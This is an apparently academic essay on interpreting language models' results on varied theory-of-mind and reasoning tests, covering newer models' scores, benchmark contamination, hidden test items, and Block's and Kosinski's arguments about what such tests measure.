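Grzankowski and colleagues recommend the opposite default, which is to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to a language model unless there is a specific reason not to, though they advise more caution about consciousness. They argue that someone who had exchanged letters with a pen pal for years would conclude that the pen pal had a mind without ever seeing them, and that it would be arbitrary to refuse the same conclusion about a machine merely because it is a machine.

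One difficulty is that a model's letters might instead come from its training on an enormous number of sentences written by people who do have minds. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this training doesn't rule out real abilities. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" amounts to a reasoning task, so a model could learn to reason by predicting words. This is a good answer to the claim that training on text makes reasoning impossible. But a model might also learn to complete the sentence because it is so common, so the reply doesn't show that we should assume the ability from the start.

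They also treat failed variants as a reason to lower one's confidence, not as a refutation. In their example, a student does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other teachers. The tutor then has reason to suspect that he cheated or that she reused questions. A single failed task would be much weaker evidence.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, make the narrower demand that people who say models are "just" predicting words justify the claim. That seems right, and people who say a model understands should justify theirs too. Neither side can settle the question by choosing a default. A researcher can report her conclusion for several starting probabilities, as in the table, to show how much it depends on them. A failure with a ratio of 18 makes a shortcut more likely than not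 even for someone who first gave it a 10% chance, while a ratio of 1.9 leaves almost everyone's estimate close to where it started.

### Holding models to an imaginary human standard

Morgan's canon protects against crediting animals with too much mental ability. Buckner warns of the opposite error, which he calls "anthropofabulation", in which we define a mental ability by what people can do and also exaggerate what people can do.

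Buckner's main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have theory of mind. Both sides agree that chimpanzees respond to what others can see when competing with them, but mostly don't when cooperating. Some researchers think success in competition is enough for a kind of theory of mind. Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics require an ability that works across very different situations, though Povinelli concedes that people don't use that ability in most everyday dealings with one another. Buckner objects that the sceptics have defined theory of mind by the best that people can do and then faulted chimpanzees for falling short of it.

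To correct this, he proposes that we choose a standard for an ability that we can apply fairly to both people and animals. He bases this rule on a passage by the philosopher David Hume, who complained that philosophers explain the mind in terms of thinking too refined for animals, children and even ordinary adults.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) extends the warning to neural networks. He is suspicious of critics who say a system lacks "real" or "genuine" learning, because they can make the standard stricter each time a system meets it. He doesn't assess language models there, though he says the same biases affect judgements about language.

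This bias would affect the assumption in the calculations above that a system with the ability fails only 5% of the time. If people fail a variant 45% of the time, the ratio drops from 18 to 2. Strachan and colleagues found that adults fail two of Ullman's alterations, so 5% is probably far too low for those. A critic who assumes that anyone with theory of mind would pass them exaggerates human performance in the way Buckner describes.

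Human mistakes don't excuse every failure by a model. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two" without noticing that Noah, not Moses, built the Ark. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died.

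In both cases, a familiar question seems to prompt a familiar answer before anyone checks the details. But Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people may fail the altered riddle less often than models do. If people failed it 10% of the time and models using a shortcut failed it 90% of the time, failure would still be nine times as likely for those models as for people.

Buckner's rule also doesn't imply that a model meets a fair standard. If nearly everyone with theory of mind can say where Mark thinks the cat is, expecting a model to do so isn't anthropofabulation.

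### When to use the average

Whether Ullman is right to reject the average depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose two machines each take a test with 90 short multiplications and 10 long ones, and both score 90%. One gets a random tenth of the problems wrong. The other gets every short problem right and every long one wrong. The average hides this difference, which matters most for working out how they multiply. To identify a method, a researcher should average the results within each kind of problem, so that a lucky or unlucky answer doesn't mislead her, and then compare the kinds.

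Someone who only wants to use a machine does need its average score, which estimates how often the machine will be right if the test has the same mix of problems as the job. A shop that multiplies only small numbers would get no errors from the second machine and one error in ten from the first. An engineer who multiplies only large numbers would find the second machine useless. The usual test scores may be a poor guide here, since *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that most AI benchmarks predict real-world performance poorly.

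Even average accuracy over the right mix of cases can mislead if some mistakes do more harm than others. Buckner describes a low-ranking animal that has to judge whether a dominant one is angry. Running away when the dominant animal isn't angry does it little harm, but failing to notice real anger could kill it. The animal may do best to run at the slightest sign of anger, even though it will be wrong much of the time. Its low accuracy wouldn't show that it can't detect anger, and an animal with higher accuracy might be more likely to die.

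## When later models pass the variants that defeated earlier ones

Developers replace their models every few months, so a critic's finding may soon concern a system that nobody uses. Ullman compared testing language models to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth had to fill a leaking basin with water. By the time somebody shows that one system can't do something, somebody else is claiming that a newer one can. He thought it reasonable to suppose that a later model would pass his own variants.

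### Ullman's changes in new stories

Newer models pass most of Ullman's variants. His paper is public, though, so they may have seen his stories and the right answers in training. To avoid this, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote one new story for each of his eight changes. In one, Jake finds a see-through box that holds toys but is labelled "nike shoes". In another, Adu puts a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school.

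They tested four reasoning models, and also tested one of them, Anthropic's Claude (version not given), with its reasoning switched off. Each story came with two questions. A right answer with sound reasoning earned one point, and an answer earned half a point if the reasoning came close or the model changed its mind when asked to explain. The GPT-3.5 column shows the number of Ullman's two prompts on which the model favoured the right answer.

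| What changed | GPT-3.5, Ullman's stories | Claude | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled container is transparent | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| The character can't read | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A trusted friend has said what is inside | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| The character filled and labelled the container | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
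| Both places the object could be are transparent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The object is on the containers instead of in them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The mover announces the plan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total out of 14 | 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The comparison with GPT-3.5 is loose because Ullman compared the probabilities of two completions and gave the model no chance to explain or correct itself. Each change also appears in only one story, and de Haan and colleagues report no scores for the question about the person who moved the object.

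They suggest that the two changes that still defeat the models require picturing the scene. But the see-through shoe box also requires that, and three of the four reasoning models got full marks on it. The wording is a more likely cause. Both failed stories keep the sentence saying that the character doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, and neither says that he looks around when he returns. In the summary of its reasoning about the flower on the chest, Claude called that missing knowledge "the key point" and described the story as a classic false-belief task. Such summaries don't always reveal how a model reached its answer, but this one is consistent with the error.

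In the control study by Strachan and colleagues, adults also failed these two alterations but did better than GPT-4 when the mover announced his plan. All four reasoning models now get full marks on a story of that kind, so across these three alterations, the newer models do well and badly on the same ones as people.

GPT-5 got one of the other questions completely wrong, but that question is faulty because nothing in the story determines the answer. Jake, who can't read, wants to drive to Leiden and comes to a road sign, and the question is which way he will turn.

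### Newer tests of theory of mind

Other tests still expose weaknesses, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded collection of stories like the one about Sally and Anne. Some of its questions are about false beliefs and others about true ones.

| Model | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct |
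|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, little reasoning | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, much reasoning | 99.5% | 28.5% |

OpenAI's o1-preview got every false-belief question right but almost two-thirds of the true-belief questions wrong. Ullman had suggested a similar bias in GPT-3.5, toward answering that people will look for things where they aren't. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it got better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. Children of about five show the same pattern, and Rakoczy's explanation of their errors could apply here too, since longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to treat an easy question as a trick. The larger o1 doesn't fit this account, because its score on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning.

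In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three sets of theory-of-mind questions and found that the reasoning models did not consistently do better. On the hardest set, which includes questions about beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues concluded that long reasoning makes models worse at such questions.

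Gong and colleagues limited a model's output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on the hardest collection cluster at exactly that length, so another cause may be that the limit cut some answers off. When Gong and colleagues stopped a smaller model's reasoning early and made it answer, its score rose, as we would expect if it had been running out of tokens.

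*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill. A persuader has to get a target to choose the persuader's preferred policy proposal out of three by revealing facts about them. The target will choose that proposal only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn two others. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and flattery or rhetoric had no effect on it.

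When the persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When they had to find this out by asking, o3 did no better than a persuader that revealed facts at random, which would succeed at most 7.5% of the time. People did significantly better than this random baseline. Moore and colleagues conclude that people build a causal model of the target's mind and that o3 relies on associations.

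The two conditions more firmly support the narrower conclusion that o3 was very good at working out what to reveal once it knew the target's state of mind, but bad at finding that out. Whether finding it out is part of theory of mind or an auxiliary demand depends on the definition, and Moore and colleagues include it in what they call *planning* theory of mind.

New models don't always fail when a task's format changes. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to make another agent believe something by acting rather than talking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief had to be false, and people also found false beliefs harder to produce. According to Prolific, the research company that collaborated on the study, GPT-5 outperformed the people. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes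 the best models' success on theory-of-mind tests as brittle under simple changes.

### Arithmetic, letter strings and planning puzzles

There is less evidence about newer models in the other disputes. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models on the arithmetic templates of Mirzadeh and colleagues. After adjusting for the difficulty of each template, they found a significant change in accuracy for eight of the 20. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant in any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked the model to write a short program. The larger numbers in the new problems accounted for some of the remaining effects. The study helps to settle how real the original drops were, but it included no newer models, so it can't show whether today's models still have them.

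Długosz and colleagues left out the problems with irrelevant clauses, which produced the largest drops. In the original study, o1-preview had the best score on those problems, 77.4% in 2024, and few scores are available for its successors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that irrelevant material still affects reasoning models on other kinds of questions. The models wrote more reasoning and became less accurate as the material more closely resembled the question.

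Training can also raise a score under one prompt and lower it under another. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino et al. (2025) trained a small coding model by rewarding correct answers, then tested it on the arithmetic problems with two extra clauses. With one worked example in the prompt, standard training cut its accuracy from 58.8% to 20.1%. With no example, a modified version of the training raised accuracy from 29.8% to 67.3%. Either comparison alone would give a misleading picture of what training does.

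In the studies described earlier, the newest models tested were ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 for letter strings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the Tower of Hanoi. These results don't establish that a model released in 2026 would fail in the same way.

### Four explanations of a later pass

A new model that passes a variant an older one failed may have gained the target ability. It may instead have overcome an auxiliary demand that kept the older model from using an ability it already had. Or its developers may have trained it on those items, so that it gives the right answers without solving the task any differently.

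The remaining possibility is that the model has learned a broader shortcut. For example, it might answer that a character is mistaken unless the story contains words such as "transparent" or "told him". This would work on most of Ullman's stories, but it would fail if the transparent box were in a dark room, or if the character didn't believe what his friend told him.

These explanations make different predictions. The third column is about models that developers finished training before the variants were published.

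| Explanation | New stories of the same kinds | Models trained before publication | New kinds of variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gained the ability | Passes | Pass, if they are otherwise as capable | Mostly passes |
| It overcame an auxiliary demand | Passes | Pass, if they can meet the demand or a researcher removes it | Passes, unless they add another demand it can't meet |
| Developers trained the items away | Fails, unless the new stories are very similar | Fail | Fails |
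| It learned a broader shortcut | Passes | Pass if ordinary text teaches the shortcut, fail if only the variants do | Fails wherever the shortcut gives the wrong answer |

The first two rows are almost the same, because both describe a model that now has the ability and can use it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to go back to the older model and remove the suspected demand. Pi and colleagues did this when they told GPT-4 that Anna recognised the ice cream. Their result suggests that part of the later improvement on such stories came from newer models making that one inference reliably.

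The new stories by de Haan and colleagues rule out memorised text as an explanation, but not practice on the same kinds of story. Their flower story follows Ullman's cat story almost sentence by sentence, and every model they tested came out after his paper, so they have no results for the third column of the table.

Their results give some reason to doubt that developers trained models to pass these items. If a developer had trained a model on Ullman's eight variants and his answers, we would expect the model to say that Adu will look on the suitcase. GPT-5 came out two and a half years after Ullman's paper and still got this wrong.

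The comparison between Claude's two settings favours the second explanation. Both settings presumably use the same parameters, so training can't easily account for the difference. Without reasoning, Claude lost half a point on each of six answers that it got fully right with reasoning. In one of these, Jake had put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" himself. Claude first answered that Jake would believe the label, but when asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that he had just put the toys there. It apparently had the information it needed but didn't use it the first time. The strongest evidence for a broader shortcut is o1-preview's scores on ParaphrasedToMi, where it did perfectly on one kind of question and badly on the opposite kind.

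### Training away

Hu and colleagues explain "training away" with a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Whenever it fails, it adds the problem and the correct answer to the table. If a critic finds that it fails on 213 × 261, it stores 55,593 and never misses that problem again, but it may still fail on 214 × 261. Over time it answers more problems correctly, and if only a limited set of numbers matters, it will eventually answer all of them, still by looking them up in the table.

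A company can do something similar with a language model by updating its parameters on published failures, or by adding examples to the text the model receives before each question. Hu and colleagues think the problem is specific to closed models, which people can use only through the company's service. A researcher who tests such a model sends her test items to the company and can't check whether it has changed the model since her last test. The model may then seem to improve from month to month even though it still solves the task in the same way. Hu and colleagues present this as a risk and don't document a case of it.

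They also say that new items won't solve the problem, because the company may train on those next. They are right about items a researcher wants to reuse, but an item that nobody has published or sent to the company is still a fair test the first time she uses it.

Ullman had the same worry in 2023 and gave it as his reason for not publishing a program that generates variants. A model could learn "a smooth tiling of the space of possible examples" from a large amount of such data without reasoning about minds. This tiling would be a broader shortcut than the growing table, because it would also cover new examples that fall between the old ones. In a footnote, he apologised that his paper was probably making things harder for later researchers.

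Hu and colleagues recommend testing models with downloadable parameters, because a downloaded copy stays the same between tests. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 such models on 192 false-belief variants, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues) tested 41 such models.

The 192 variants come from a study published in 2023, so they could have been in the training data of a frozen model released later. To rule this out, researchers need either a model whose training ended before the variants were published or new items written after the model's training ended. Testing only open models also leaves the question unanswered for closed ones, including GPT-5.

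### Hidden test items

Keeping the items secret is another protection. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, keeps some of them unpublished. People can solve every environment. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) reports that the best score by a leading model at launch was 0.50%. Its later reports, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), give scores of 30.16% and 62.7% for those models.

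Memorised answers are a poor explanation for this rise, because the models' developers didn't have the items to train on. The items aren't completely secret, since the foundation has to run a closed model on its developer's computers. Developers can also train models on published environments of the same type, which could teach them a broader shortcut.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% on the same day with a different one. The foundation uses its standard harness for every company's models. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view as a game goes on. Both scores came from the same model, so the 37-point gap can't come from a change in the model. Anyone who compared the March score with the 99.9% would mistake some of the software's help for growth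 in the model's ability, so the foundation treats the 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

### What a later pass shows about the earlier model

If a child fails a false-belief test at three and passes it at five, her success doesn't show that she could have passed at three. A later language model's success is even weaker evidence about an earlier model's ability, because the two are different systems. GPT-5 has different parameters and training from GPT-3.5, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

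De Haan and colleagues come close to making this inference. They argue that the older models already had most of the skills they needed, but that odd prompts disturbed their reasoning. They rely mainly on work by Yang Yue and colleagues, who found that training a model to reason makes it better at finding answers it could already produce before that training, given enough attempts.

This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had the ability, because it isn't the base model of any model they tested. The standard is also too easy to meet when a question has two possible answers. A model that picks at random between the chest and the suitcase has a 99.9% chance of giving the right answer at least once in ten attempts.

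The inference is much stronger within a single model. If Claude, with the same parameters, passes a story when it reasons and fails it when it doesn't, then the failure didn't show that it lacked the ability. Showing the same for GPT-3.5 would have required getting GPT-3.5 itself to pass.

A later pass refutes the claim that the earlier failure revealed a limit no language model could overcome. Mirzadeh and colleagues came close to that claim when they suggested that models cannot do genuine logical reasoning. Ullman, by contrast, wrote that the models hadn't learned anything like theory of mind "yet", and that machines could in principle have any human mental ability. A critic can still argue that models that answer immediately have such a limit, because the newer models write out their working first. If developers trained the newer models on the test items, the pass shows only that a model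 can give those answers, and the ability itself may still be beyond language models.

### Kosinski's dilemma

In his first paper, Kosinski argued that either models that pass the standard tests have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it. As Ullman paraphrases it, anyone who chooses the second option needs to re-examine the tests, and perhaps stop using them on people.

In 2023, Ullman could reply that the dilemma didn't arise, because GPT-3.5 failed his variants and so didn't really pass the tests. That reply is much weaker for the newer models. Every model that de Haan and colleagues tested answered their basic Sally and Anne stories correctly, and the reasoning models passed most of the variants too.

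Ullman's other reply, that people also judge a mind by the process behind its behaviour, still applies. He supports it with a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagined a machine with a stored list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine wouldn't be intelligent at all, even though it could converse as well as a person, because it would only be looking things up.

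If Block is right, both options in the dilemma can be false, because false-belief tests could measure theory of mind in children and something else in language models.

De Haan and colleagues take the opposite view. They follow Alan Turing in holding that a system has a skill if it acts as if it does, which rules out a machine like Block's that acts intelligently without being intelligent. They still accept that failing a variant can count against a skill, because the failure is part of the system's behaviour.

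Block's argument shows that a system could pass a test without having the ability being tested, but not that any actual model does. No computer could hold his list, because the number of possible conversations grows enormously with their length. A language model that handles many new stories must therefore use a more compact method than looking them up, and the dispute is about what that method is.

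### Could any behaviour change a sceptic's mind?

A sceptic who accepts Block's point still can't dismiss every success if she counts failures as evidence. If failing a variant would make her less confident that a model has theory of mind, passing it has to make her more confident, at least slightly, because her confidence before the test is an average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely each result is.

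In the earlier illustrative numbers, a system with the ability passes a variant 95% of the time and one using a shortcut passes 10% of the time, so one pass favours the ability by 9.5 to 1. A sceptic who began by giving the ability a 10% chance should now give it about 51%, and about 91% after a second, independent pass.

A pass is much weaker evidence of the ability if the developers may have trained the model on that variant. Suppose there is an even chance that they did, and that the training would make the model pass 95% of the time even without the ability. One pass then favours the ability by only about 1.8 to 1, which raises the sceptic's estimate that the model has it from 10% to 17%. She can therefore consistently treat a failure on a published variant as strong evidence and a later pass on the same variant as weak evidence. She can't discount a pass on a new, unpublished variant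 for this reason.

A sceptic might reply that the model has learned a broader shortcut that also handles the new variant. This is a reasonable hypothesis if she can say where the shortcut would fail, because researchers can then test it there. Ullman's "smooth tiling" has no such limits. If it can cover any example that a model passes, no behaviour could count against it. A defender who redraws the limits of a "narrow ability" after each failure makes the same mistake. A sceptic who relies on an unlimited tiling would have to look for evidence inside the model, as Prakash and colleagues did.

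Some sceptics do commit to a behavioural test. Muchovej and colleagues specified what a coherent theory of mind should predict across two settings before they compared GPT-4o's answers with those predictions. Moore and colleagues say they would count better-than-chance persuasion as a sign of planning theory of mind when the persuader has to discover the target's state of mind. They generated their games with a program, so researchers can produce new ones for each model they test.

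Many of the human participants found Moore and colleagues' test hard. A few won every game they played, but the overall success rate was only moderate. People also seemed to stop using this kind of planning when the target was another person, who might volunteer information or respond to rhetoric. A model that failed the test could still understand people as well as many of us do in ordinary conversation.
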